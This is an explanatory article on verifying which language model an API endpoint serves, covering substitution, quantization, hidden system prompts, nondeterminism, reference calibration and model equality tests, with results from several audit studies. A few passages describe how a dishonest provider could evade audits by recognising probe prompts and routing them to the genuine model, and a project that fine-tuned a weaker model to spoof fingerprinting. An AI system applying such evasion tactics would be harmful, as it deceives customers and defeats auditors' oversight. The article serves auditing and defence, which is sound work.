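# Verifying which language model an API serves: reference samples, log probabilities and trusted hardware

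## What an auditor of a served model is trying to establish

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour comes mainly from its weights, billions of numbers set during training. Most users of large models don't own enough computing power to run them, so they use an application programming interface (API). The customer sends a prompt and the name of a model, a company's servers compute an answer, and the customer pays by the token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Nothing in the answer shows which weights produced it, and the company may have run a smaller model, a compressed copy or an older version instead of the one requested. Verifying a served model means gathering evidence, from outside the company's servers, about what produced the answers.

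### The parties

The developer trains the model, as Meta does for the Llama models and OpenAI for GPT-5. The provider runs it and sells access at an endpoint, which is an API address for one named model. Sometimes one company does both. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with the hardware can become a provider. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, examined nine companies that compete to sell access to Llama models.

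Resellers resell access that they get from someone else. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) describes serving chains that also include aggregators, storefronts that pass each request to one of many providers. Any link in the chain can alter requests and answers. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) lists gateways that fill in default settings, rewrite prompts, insert policy instructions and re-encode answers. Much of this is routine, and the customer sees none of it.

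The auditor may be a customer, a researcher checking their own experiment, a regulator, or a third party working for any of them. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) assumes a third-party auditor who sees no weights, server logs or routing decisions. Such an auditor has to compare the endpoint with a reference, ideally a copy of the claimed model's weights that the auditor trusts and can run. For closed models, no such copy exists outside the developer. If the suspect is a reseller, the auditor can use the developer's own API as the reference instead. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) notes that when the suspect is the developer, the auditor can only compare the API with its own past samples, which reveals change but does not identify the model.

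### How a model produces a token

At each step the model computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. For Llama 3 that is 128,256 numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to each logit and dividing each result by the total:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.107, gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The natural logarithms of these probabilities, called log probabilities or logprobs, are -0.41, -1.41 and -2.41. The server draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one. The log probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens.

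Customers can usually adjust how the next token is sampled by setting the temperature, which divides every logit before the softmax. A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token, and a high one spreads it across more tokens.

| Token | Logit | Probability, temperature 1 | Log probability, temperature 1 | Probability, temperature 0.5 | Probability, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
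| A | 2 | 0.665 | -0.41 | 0.867 | 0.506 |
| B | 1 | 0.245 | -1.41 | 0.117 | 0.307 |
| C | 0 | 0.090 | -2.41 | 0.016 | 0.186 |

As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of choosing token A approaches 1. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold and discards the rest. With a threshold of 0.9, A and B together reach 0.910, so C is discarded and their probabilities rise to 0.731 and 0.269.

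The small example also shows why log probabilities are useful. If a change in the served model lowers A's logit from 2 to 1.9, A's probability falls from 0.665 to 0.643 and its log probability from -0.41 to -0.44. An auditor who sees only sampled tokens needs roughly 7,000 draws from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. An auditor who can read the log probability would need only one request if identical requests always returned identical numbers, but the numbers vary slightly.

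### What "this is model X" can mean

Zhou and colleagues formally define what the customer is entitled to as service integrity, which has two conditions. First, on every prompt in an agreed workload, the distribution of the served model's complete output must lie within a tolerance ε of the contracted model's, under the published settings. Second, the bill must equal the published price applied to the tokens the service actually consumed. The first condition combines several claims that can fail separately.

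The most obvious claim to check is that the provider runs the weights of the model it advertises. A provider that runs different weights commits model substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the possible substitutes: a smaller model of the same family (8 billion parameters where the customer paid for 70 billion), a model from another family, or a fine-tuned variant, which is the same model after further training.

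They also count quantization, which stores or computes the weights at lower numerical precision. Going from 16 bits per weight to 8 halves the memory the weights need and often speeds up the computation. The stated precision should be treated as a separate claim, because a provider that advertises an 8-bit version and serves one isn't deceiving anyone.

An auditor may also check the decoding settings, since a customer who asks for temperature 1 and gets 0.7 receives samples from the wrong distribution even if the weights are right. Auditors disagree on whether this matters. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, leave temperature and reasoning effort out of their audit on the ground that changing them earns a gateway no extra profit when customers pay per token. That is reasonable for detecting fraud, but not for a researcher whose results depend on the settings.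 Gao and colleagues include wrongly implemented decoding parameters among the distortions that matter.

Providers and middlemen often place hidden prompts ahead of the customer's text, which changes the wording of the answers but not the model's weights. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) injected such prompts into endpoints that served the correct model, and two existing text-based tests flagged those endpoints 67% and 53% of the time. The paper calls these false accusations, which is fair if the claim under test is that the endpoint serves the right weights, but the tests were correct if the claim is that the customer is talking to the plain model. An auditor should therefore write down the claim before testing it.

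Customers also expect an API to serve the same model it served last month. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out that software and research both rely on this, but most updates go unmonitored because existing audits cost too much to repeat. Drift, a change over time in what one endpoint serves, breaks a promise only if the provider said or implied that the model would stay fixed. Providers sell the same weights under dated names, which imply a fixed model, and under rolling "latest" names, which do not.

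All of this may hold for some requests and fail for others. In partial substitution the provider diverts a fraction of the traffic, which Zhang and colleagues write as a mixture,

*Q* = (1 − ε)*P* + ε*R*,

where *P* is the honest model's output distribution, *R* the substitute's and ε here the diverted fraction. With ε at 10%, an auditor has to send 29 requests for a 95% chance that even one reaches the substitute. At 0.8% the number is 373. And reaching the substitute is only the start, since the auditor still has to recognise its answer among hundreds of genuine ones. Proposals for audits therefore tend to assume a floor. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a scheme based on verifiable computation, assumes that a malicious server misbehaves on at least 10% of queries.

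The remaining claim is that the provider bills correctly. A provider can overcharge by reporting more tokens than the model generated, or by making the model generate more than the task needs. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) is about auditing for the second practice, in which the token count is accurate. Both practices are easier with models that "reason" before they answer, because providers bill for reasoning text that they do not show. Even a perfect check of the weights would not catch a false count, and it might not catch unnecessary tokens.

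### The audit as a hypothesis test

Two samples of text from the same model differ by chance, so an auditor cannot compare answers one by one and has to test whether the differences are larger than chance would explain. Cai and colleagues state this as a choice between two hypotheses. The null hypothesis is that the advertised model's probability of giving answer *y* to prompt *x*, *P*spec(*y*|*x*), equals the endpoint's probability, *P*actual(*y*|*x*), for every prompt in the population the auditor draws from. The alternative is that they differ for some prompt. The auditor computes a score that grows with the difference between the samples, works out how high it could get by chance when the endpoint serves the advertised model, and flags the endpoint if the score exceeds that threshold.

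The test can flag an honest endpoint or miss a dishonest one. The false-alarm rate is the chance of flagging an honest endpoint, and the auditor sets it, commonly at 5%, by choosing the threshold. Power is the chance of flagging a dishonest endpoint. The auditor can't set it directly because it depends on the number of samples and on what the provider did. The same test usually has less power against 8-bit weights than against a swap to another family of models, so a claim that a test "has 80% power" is incomplete unless it names the substitution.

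Even with a 5% false-alarm rate, a large share of the endpoints a test flags can be honest. Suppose 10 endpoints in 100 cheat and the test has 80% power. On average, it flags 8 of the cheating endpoints and 4.5 of the 90 honest ones, so more than a third of the flagged endpoints are honest. An auditor who tests an honest endpoint every month for a year has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Auditors therefore have reason to retest a flagged endpoint with fresh samples before accusing anyone.

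A pass is weaker evidence still. The auditor did not find a difference with these prompts and this many samples, and a test with little power passes nearly every provider. No provider can meet a standard of exact equality on different hardware, so a large enough sample would flag even an honest one. Zhou and colleagues' definition therefore includes a tolerance, but someone has to decide how large it should be, and it permits any cheaper substitute that fits within it.

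Researchers often report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots power against false-alarm rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen score from a dishonest endpoint is higher than one from an honest endpoint, with ties counting half. If honest endpoints score 1, 2 and 3 and dishonest ones score 2, 4 and 5, the dishonest score is higher in 7 of the 9 pairs and tied in one, so the AUC is 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Because the AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, it is convenient for comparing methods, but it doesn't show what share of dishonest endpoints a test will catch at a false-alarm rate the auditor can accept.

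### Three kinds of provider

How hard this is depends on the kind of provider the auditor faces. Some providers make mistakes, which can look much like fraud from outside. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded the answers of its Claude models in August and September of that year. From 5 August, Anthropic misrouted about 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made this worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Routing was also "sticky", so a customer who landed on a wrong server tended to stay there. A second bug, which began on 25 August, gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, such as Thai characters in the middle of an English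 answer.

The remaining bug came from an approximate method that the servers used to find the most probable tokens quickly. It sometimes dropped the most probable token. If this happened to token A in the three-token example above, an answer that should start with A two times in three would never do so. Nobody had replaced the model or saved any money, but the distribution was badly wrong on the affected requests.

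Anthropic began investigating in late August and deployed the routing fix on 4 September, a month after the bug first appeared. Its evaluations had missed the problem, which the company attributed partly to Claude often recovering well from isolated mistakes. User complaints conflicted because each bug affected different platforms at different rates. An outside auditor sending a few dozen prompts would probably have done no better at detecting an error rate of 0.8%, since Anthropic took weeks even with full access to its servers. Anthropic also wrote in the post that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Customers have to take the company's word for this, and auditing is meant to let them check.

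Other providers cut costs without watching for auditors. The best evidence for them comes from unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, which sell access to closed models with their own credentials, get around the developers' regional restrictions and do not document where the answers come from. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17. The researchers then tested eight models at each of three services, 24 endpoints in all, between September and December 2025. Their main tool was LLMmap, a fingerprinting program that sends a fixed set of queries and reports which known model the answers most resemble.

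Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a model other than the one being sold. In a controlled trial on endpoints serving known models, the same method raised false alarms 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions, so false alarms would explain fewer than one of the eleven. Two services sold as GPT-5 returned answers that matched GLM-4-9B, an open-weight model with only 9 billion parameters, and one of them charged the full official price.

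Of the eleven mismatches, four pointed to a different developer's model, as one would expect from a provider saving money. Three more involved DeepSeek models, including two cases where a reasoning model's answers matched its non-reasoning counterpart. The other four matched a larger or newer model related to the advertised one, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini. Saving money would be a strange reason for those four substitutions. Convenience in routing, or a fingerprint that confuses closely related models, seems likelier. Zhang and colleagues say that a match supports an identification but does not prove it or establish the operator's intent. They also decline to extend the result to the 14 services they did not test.

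Gemini-2.5-flash, a Google model, passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers, but its accuracy on a set of medical exam questions fell from 83.82% at Google's own API to about 37% at each of them. The researchers conjecture that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short. If so, the resellers served the claimed weights but not the claimed settings, and a test of identity alone would have approved all three.

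The evasive provider is the difficult case because it treats suspected audits differently. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that compares incoming prompts with known benchmarks and stock questions such as "What model are you?", by exact match or by similarity. It sends whatever looks like an audit to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. It can also substitute less often when the pattern of requests looks suspicious. An auditor can respond by sending prompts that resemble ordinary traffic and change every time.

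Bruckner argues that a provider that cannot recognise the probes would have to imitate the claimed model's distribution on arbitrary prompts, which "is tantamount to running" the claimed model. This holds for arbitrary prompts, but real audits use a family of prompts, and the provider has to match the model only on that family. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite a 2026 project, GhostPrint, that fine-tuned a weaker model to spoof fingerprinting audits. An auditor's protection therefore depends on how much of the probe design the provider can guess.

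### Three kinds of access

An auditor who has only text gathers a reference sample, a set of outputs from the reference weights or another trusted source, and compares it statistically with outputs from the endpoint. Every API returns text, so the auditor needs no one's permission and can disguise the requests as ordinary use. The auditor has to assume that the reference is the claimed model, run with the same settings as the endpoint. Because each answer is a random draw, the comparison requires many answers.

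Some endpoints also return log probabilities, usually for the chosen token or for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These reflect the model's arithmetic much more directly than the sampled words do. Cai and colleagues reported that in March 2025 OpenAI and DeepSeek returned the top 20, several other services returned five or one, and Anthropic, Mistral, Nebius and Amazon Bedrock returned none. Several providers had restricted related features after researchers showed how to use those features to reconstruct a model's full logits. The provider's own software reports the log probabilities, so an evasive provider can fetch them from the genuine model when it suspects a test.

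A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter using software. The hardware can sign an attestation, a statement containing a cryptographic hash (the measurement) of the code and data loaded into the TEE. The customer compares this hash with the one that the claimed software and weights should produce. The auditor then checks a signature instead of sampling the model's outputs, and trusts the chip maker and whoever published the expected hash instead of the provider. A signature without attestation proves much less. Guan's scheme has an API sign the link between a request and its response, which he says proves nothing about the weights or hidden prompts. Customers can use a TEE to check a model only if the provider offers it.

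## Building a trusted reference and measuring normal variation

When a provider offers no attestation, the auditor has to compare the endpoint's answers with a reference, and the choice of reference limits what the comparison can prove. The reference can come from published weights that the auditor runs, the developer's own API, earlier answers saved from the endpoint, or a test suite that the developer publishes for checking other hosts.

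| Reference | What a match supports | What can mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights, run by the auditor | The endpoint behaves like those weights under the auditor's settings | A faulty copy or a wrong setting on the auditor's side |
| The developer's API | The reseller's service behaves like the developer's | Updates to the developer's service, or extra processing that the reseller lacks |
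| The endpoint's own past answers | The endpoint has not noticeably changed | A substitute that was already there at the first sample |
| The developer's test suite | The endpoint does the tested tasks about as well as the developer's service | A provider that recognises the test prompts |

Running the weights gives the auditor the most control, because they can fix every setting, draw as many samples as the test needs and read the probability of every token. However, the largest open models need whole servers of graphics processors (GPUs). Using the developer's API as the reference avoids the need for this hardware, but if the developer updates its service between the auditor's sampling of that API and the reseller's, an honest reseller will appear to be serving a different model. The auditor should therefore query both APIs on the same days.

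An outsider checking a closed model can only compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's API, or the developer's current answers with its past ones. Test suites seldom help, because developers write them for models that other companies host, and the best-known suite takes its reference answers from the developer's own API anyway.

### A developer's test for other hosts

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and many companies host them. Users complained that hosted copies handled tool calls badly. (A tool call is a structured request, such as a web search, that the model writes for the customer's software to carry out.) The company responded with a public test, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which sends 4,000 requests to a vendor and records whether the model called a tool on each one. It scores the vendor's agreement with the official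 API as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the requests on which both called a tool, FP those on which only the vendor did, and FN those on which only the official API did.

Moonshot first tested its own API repeatedly to see how much the F1 score varied. For K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, the average was 76% and the lowest score was 75.81%. If two runs each call a tool 1,958 times, as the official run did, an F1 of 76% means they agree on about 1,490 calls and each makes about 470 that the other doesn't. Moonshot's own servers would have failed a test that required 100%. The company set the pass mark at 73%. For K2-0905, an earlier model tested at a lower temperature, the average was 84% and the pass mark was 80%.

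In November 2025, 11 of 13 other deployments reached the pass mark for K2 Thinking and 12 of 14 did for K2-0905. The lowest score was 50.60%, from Nebius, which called a tool on 644 requests when the official API had called one on 1,274. The score is a coarse measure, though, because an endpoint that called a tool on every request would still get 66% on the K2 Thinking test, seven points short of a pass. Chutes, which called a tool on 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, got 68.10%. Moonshot also set the margin below the official average by judgement and states no false-alarm rate for it.

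A second measure is the share of tool calls whose contents follow the format that the customer specified. Moonshot's API scored 100%. Six of the 12 deployments that passed the agreement test for K2-0905 scored between 72% and 76%, so a deployment could call tools at the right moments and still get the format wrong in about a quarter of the calls.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader successor, released with the company's K2.6 model. It first checks that the vendor enforces the right decoding settings, then runs image-reading tests, a mathematics competition with long answers, and a coding test that Moonshot has not published. The long answers expose damage from quantization and server cache bugs that short tests miss. The full sequence took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot reports that gaps between third-party APIs and its own were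 widespread, and that misused decoding settings explained a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores users had reported.

Moonshot designed these tests to find engineering faults, and a pass is weak evidence that the API serves the claimed model. A capable substitute might do the tasks equally well, and a provider trying to avoid detection could send prompts it recognises to the real model. Moonshot publishes only half of the tool-call prompts, which makes the other half harder to recognise.

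### What has to match

A difference between the endpoint and the reference is evidence of different weights only if the auditor has matched the tokenizer, chat template, numerical precision, decoding settings and system prompt.

The tokenizer splits text into tokens, and a reference that splits the prompt differently gives the model a different input. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested model files in the official library of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Of 305 files, 26 lacked the setting that selects the right splitting rule. In one family, this changed 6% to 8% of prompt tokens, mostly indentation and spacing, and every file wrote code badly. The other 14 files without the setting worked, so Patodiya doesn't claim that the missing setting caused the failures.

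The chat template turns a conversation into the single string that the model continues, with markers for each speaker. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer used vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, to run Moonshot's test on the official K2-0905 weights. Only 218 tool calls succeeded, compared with 1,286 on the official API. The software was leaving out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. After fixes to the template, the same weights made 1,007 successful calls and the F1 reached 83.57%, about as close to the official API as two runs of that API are to each other.

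The repaired set-up still produced 318 invalid calls, many of them to tools the request had not offered. Moonshot's API prevents this by restricting which tokens the model may generate. It also renames earlier tool calls in the conversation to match the format the model expects. An auditor who uses a developer's API as the reference is therefore comparing the endpoint with both the weights and this surrounding software, so a host that runs exactly the right weights can fail the comparison.

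The right precision is the one the developer specifies, which may not be the highest. Moonshot AI's documentation for Kimi K2.6 describes native 4-bit weights, so a 4-bit endpoint for that model matches the developer's specification.

Decoding settings need their own test because an endpoint can accept a setting and then ignore it. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) sent 20 prompts to 36 endpoints at temperature 0 and at temperature 1, then compared the openings of the answers. Six endpoints appeared to ignore the temperature. For models whose developer fixes the settings, EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* requests forbidden values, which a compliant vendor must reject. Cai and colleagues point out that an undisclosed temperature also makes benchmark comparisons unreliable, since the provider can blame a low score on the temperature.

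A hidden system prompt is the hardest item to match because the auditor cannot read it. Mei and colleagues audited an endpoint whose provider documents that it adds a system prompt, and they flagged the endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones.

### A reference can be broken

Even an official copy of a model may not work. Patodiya gave each of the 305 Ollama files a short set of programming tasks and retested the suspect files on a 164-task benchmark. Seven files each solved at most six of the benchmark tasks. All seven were versions of models with at most four billion parameters, stored at nominally two or three bits per weight. They did not crash or refuse. One wrote a fluent introduction, a function header and a description of the function, but no code.

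Patodiya rebuilt five files from the original weights, and each file matched its rebuild in every tensor (the arrays that hold the weights). The files were therefore exactly what the compression recipe produces, which rules out corruption. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, Patodiya then added an importance matrix, which contains statistics from sample text that guide the rounding of the weights. At three of the four failing compression levels, the score rose from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks. The 1.5-billion-parameter version still worked when compressed with the same recipe without the matrix.

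An auditor who used one of the broken files as a reference would flag every honest host of that model. Checking the file's hash would not help, since a match proves only that the auditor has the published file. A second source may have the same file. Patodiya found one file in the Ollama library that was byte-identical to two uploads elsewhere under unrelated names, and its weights also matched those of a third. Comparing different distributors' builds can also mislead. The first version of the study compared the failing files with another distributor's builds, which were made with an importance matrix, and wrongly concluded that the conversions were defective.

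It is safer to start from the developer's original files and check that they work before using them. Patodiya's 15-task screen takes about 30 seconds of computing per file. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, also identified the five broken files Patodiya measured. Their perplexity was 27 to 5,700 times that of the uncompressed model, while the matching 4-bit files stayed within about 5% of it.

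### Why identical requests give different numbers

Even with a working reference and matching settings, the endpoint and the reference will disagree slightly. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the result of a sum depends on the order of addition. The bfloat16 format, which many models use, keeps eight significant binary digits, so above 256 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. If the two ones are added first, the result is 258. Chips usually keep running sums at higher precision, which reduces these errors but doesn't remove them.

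The order of the sums depends on how the server divides the work. Servers process requests from many customers together in batches, and the batch size changes how the software splits long sums into blocks, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains. The numbers one customer gets therefore depend on how busy the server is. They also depend on the GPU model and software version, which determine the available routines.

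Mixture-of-experts models add another source of variation. They contain many subnetworks, or experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) note in *DiFR* that limits on each expert's capacity can make a token's route depend on the other requests in the batch. The batch can therefore affect which weights the server uses for the token, as well as how it rounds.

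Most of these differences are tiny, but they can change the text under greedy decoding, where the server always takes the most probable token. If two tokens are almost tied, a rounding error can change which one the server picks, and the model then continues from a different text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that this effect is especially pronounced in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can grow into a different chain of thought and affect accuracy.

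In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times with greedy decoding on vLLM and got 80 distinct outputs. The company argued that the main cause was varying load on the server, which changes the batch size. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish their additions in random order, but the company argued that a model's normal computation rarely uses such additions. It also said that servers running on other kinds of chip have the same problem (quoted in Willison, 2025). When the company rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected their results, all 1,000 outputs were identical, though the model ran more slowly. This makes bit-exact recomputation possible, but only if the auditor has the same hardware and software as the provider.

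Agreement is worse across different companies. Cai and colleagues sent 100 ordinary chat prompts to several API services with greedy decoding and compared the answers with local runs of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. No answer matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched when the provider and the auditor used the same random numbers. If 98% of tokens matched independently, a 300-token answer would match in full about once in 430 attempts. A mismatch between two answers is therefore no evidence of substitution.

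### Setting the threshold after measuring the spread

Honest endpoints differ from the reference, so the auditor has to measure how much before deciding what counts as suspicious. To calibrate the test, the auditor repeatedly runs the claimed model on trusted hardware and scores its outputs against the reference exactly as in a real audit. The threshold for suspicion is the score that only 5% of these honest runs exceed.

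A threshold based on a single configuration is too strict, because honest providers use different GPUs, decoding defaults and system prompts. Mei and colleagues therefore define a set *C* of legitimate configurations and call an endpoint honest if its answers come from the claimed model running under one of them. This is a composite null hypothesis, meaning that it includes many possible distributions.

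Suppose an audit gives each batch of answers a score that rises as the answers differ more from the reference. On the developer's default settings, scores are normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, so 5% of audits of an honest provider using those settings score above 13.29. A second honest provider uses another GPU and averages 10.5. A third applies a presence penalty, a setting that discourages the model from reusing tokens, and averages 12. A dishonest provider averages 16.

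| Endpoint | Mean score | Flagged above 13.29 (default settings only) | Flagged above 14.43 (all honest scores pooled) | Flagged above 15.29 (highest single threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, default settings | 10 | 5% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Honest, another GPU | 10.5 | 8% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Honest, presence penalty | 12 | 26% | 11% | 5% |
| Dishonest | 16 | 91% | 78% | 64% |

The threshold from one configuration flags the honest provider that uses the penalty in about a quarter of audits. Karvonen and colleagues suggest pooling the scores from all acceptable configurations. With equal numbers from each, this holds the average false-alarm rate at 5% but still flags this provider 11% of the time. Mei and colleagues compute the 95th percentile separately for each configuration and use the largest as the threshold. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% for every honest provider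 in the set, but power falls from 91% to 64%.

These numbers are invented, but Mei and colleagues saw the same effect on real endpoints. Their set had 16 to 19 configurations, including different temperatures, penalties and precisions. When they removed the five with penalties, one of their audits flagged the model developer's own endpoint 26.9% of the time, apparently because the developer applies a presence penalty by default. With the penalties included, the highest rate for any ordinary honest endpoint in that audit was 3.5%. They also saw the loss of power. With 200 requests, two older text-based tests calibrated on the same set detected none of the simulated endpoints that substituted another model on 10% of requests.

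An auditor who knows more about the provider can accept fewer configurations as honest. Karvonen and colleagues had trouble telling a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on a mixture-of-experts model when they accepted two types of GPU as honest. Detection was much better when the provider and the auditor used the same type. For a closed model, the auditor can't run the model in other configurations and can only query the developer's API repeatedly, at different times of day, to see how much its outputs vary.

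Whoever chooses the set of legitimate configurations also decides which substitutions the audit will allow. Mei and colleagues included 4-bit weights in their set, and their audit rarely flagged three Qwen endpoints that serve 4-bit weights (at most 0.3% of the time). A customer who had paid for 16-bit weights would need a set that excludes 4-bit weights.

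## Testing returned text against the reference

Once an auditor has a working reference and knows how much honest providers' endpoints vary, the remaining step is to compare the API's text with the reference text. Most current methods build on model equality testing, which Gao and colleagues proposed in 2024, or use it as a baseline.

### Model equality testing

The auditor chooses some prompts and collects several answers to each, from the endpoint and from the reference. If both run the same model, an endpoint answer should resemble a reference answer about as closely as two reference answers resemble each other. A function called a kernel scores the resemblance. Gao and colleagues tried several and settled on the Hamming kernel, which lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where they have the same token:

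*k*(*y*, *y*′) = Σᵢ 1{*y*ᵢ = *y*′ᵢ}

The test combines these scores into the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD),

MMD(*P*, *Q*) = E[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q*′)] − 2E[*k*(*p*, *q*)],

where *p* and *p*′ are two answers from the reference, *q* and *q*′ are two from the endpoint, and E stands for the average. If the sources are identical, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

In this example, the prompt is "The cat slept on" and each word of the answer is one token. The reference returns *the red mat*, *the red rug* and *the old mat*. The endpoint returns *a soft bed*, *a soft mat* and *the soft bed*. The three pairs of reference answers match in 2, 2 and 1 positions, an average of 1.67, and the three pairs of endpoint answers have the same average. The nine pairs of one reference answer and one endpoint answer match in 5 positions in total, an average of 0.56. The estimated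 MMD is 1.67 + 1.67 − 2 × 0.56 = 2.22.

A permutation test shows whether an MMD of 2.22 is large. If the endpoint serves the reference model, the labels "reference" and "endpoint" are arbitrary, so the auditor pools the six answers and recomputes the MMD for each of the ten ways to split them into two groups of three. The original split gives 2.22, and none of the other nine gives more than 0.56. The p-value is the share of splits with an MMD at least as large as the observed one, here 1 in 10. With three answers per group, the test can never reach the usual 5% level, however different the answers look. With four per group, there are 35 splits and the p-value can be as low as 3%.

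The MMD is also the squared distance between the two sources' token frequencies at each position. Each answer can be written as a list of zeros and ones, with an entry for every combination of position and token, and averaging the lists for each source gives these frequencies. The test cannot detect a change that leaves them the same. For example, a model that answers *yes yes* or *no no* with equal probability has the same frequencies as one that answers *yes no* or *no yes* with equal probability, so this kernel cannot distinguish them with any number of samples. Some kernels detect every difference, but they need many more samples. The strictest kernel counts only identical answers, and a small sample of long texts may not contain any.

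Gao and colleagues tested the method with 25 prompts, each a 100-character fragment of Wikipedia in one of five languages, which the model continued for up to 50 tokens. With an average of 10 samples per prompt, or 250 from each side, the median power was 77.4% at a 5% false-alarm rate. That median covers five models and four alterations: weights at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and a watermark, which is a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text. Power varied widely across these cases, as a selection of their results against 32-bit reference weights shows.

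| Model | Power against 4-bit weights | Power against 8-bit weights | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The test flagged the 8-bit copy of Gemma-2 9B at the same rate as the unmodified model. A model's size and maker don't reliably predict the test's power, which was 0.79 for one 8-billion-parameter version of Llama and 0.08 for another. An auditor therefore has to measure the power for the particular model before drawing conclusions from a pass.

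A swap to a different model is much easier to detect. Many APIs return plain text without token boundaries, so Gao and colleagues repeated the test on characters, which makes detection harder. The test caught swaps between model families in every trial, but missed about a quarter of swaps between closely related models such as Llama-3.1 8B and 70B.

In the summer of 2024, *Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?* tested 31 endpoints at nine companies, serving four Llama models. It counted an endpoint as different only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights that Meta had published. Eleven endpoints failed, including all of Perplexity's, whose Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo is. Azure, Deepinfra and Together.ai passed everything. Together.ai had disclosed that it quantized its models, so a pass did not require full precision.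 The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of its authors, co-founded Together.ai. No audit on a single set of prompts cost more than a dollar. These results describe the market in 2024 and are weak evidence about any provider now. Anyscale, one of the nine, withdrew its endpoints before data collection had finished.

### Diverting only some of the requests

A provider that replaces the model on every request is the easy case. Suppose it diverts a fraction *r* of requests to a substitute *R* and answers the rest honestly. Write μ for a source's average list of zeros and ones. The endpoint's average is then a blend,

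μ_Q = (1 − *r*)μ_P + *r*μ_R,

and subtracting it from the reference average leaves μ_P − μ_Q = *r*(μ_P − μ_R). The MMD is the square of that length:

MMD(*P*, *Q*) = *r*² × MMD(*P*, *R*).

If a provider diverts 20% of requests, the squared distance is 4% of what it would be if every request were diverted, and at 10% it is 1%. The scatter of honest scores doesn't shrink with the diverted fraction *r*, but it is inversely proportional to the number of answers, so the auditor needs about 1/*r*² times as many answers to keep the same statistical power. The 250 answers become 6,250 at a 20% diversion and 25,000 at 10%. The 25,000 short answers might cost less than $100, but the provider would almost certainly notice the same 25 prompts arriving a thousand times each.

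Cai and colleagues at Berkeley tested how well text-only methods detect a provider that mixes models. With 20% of requests going to an 8-bit copy, the power of the MMD test fell to chance, so it flagged the dishonest endpoint about as often as it would an honest one. This is unsurprising given the formula. An 8-bit copy is often barely distinguishable from the original even when it serves every request, and sending it only 20% of requests shrinks that small distance to 4% of its value.

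### Ranking each answer

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried to get more evidence from each request. They summarise the Berkeley experiments as showing that asking a model what it is does not distinguish sizes, versions or precisions, and that a classifier trained on a model's prose does not detect quantization. Their test, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, uses the reference weights both to generate samples for comparison and to judge the returned text.

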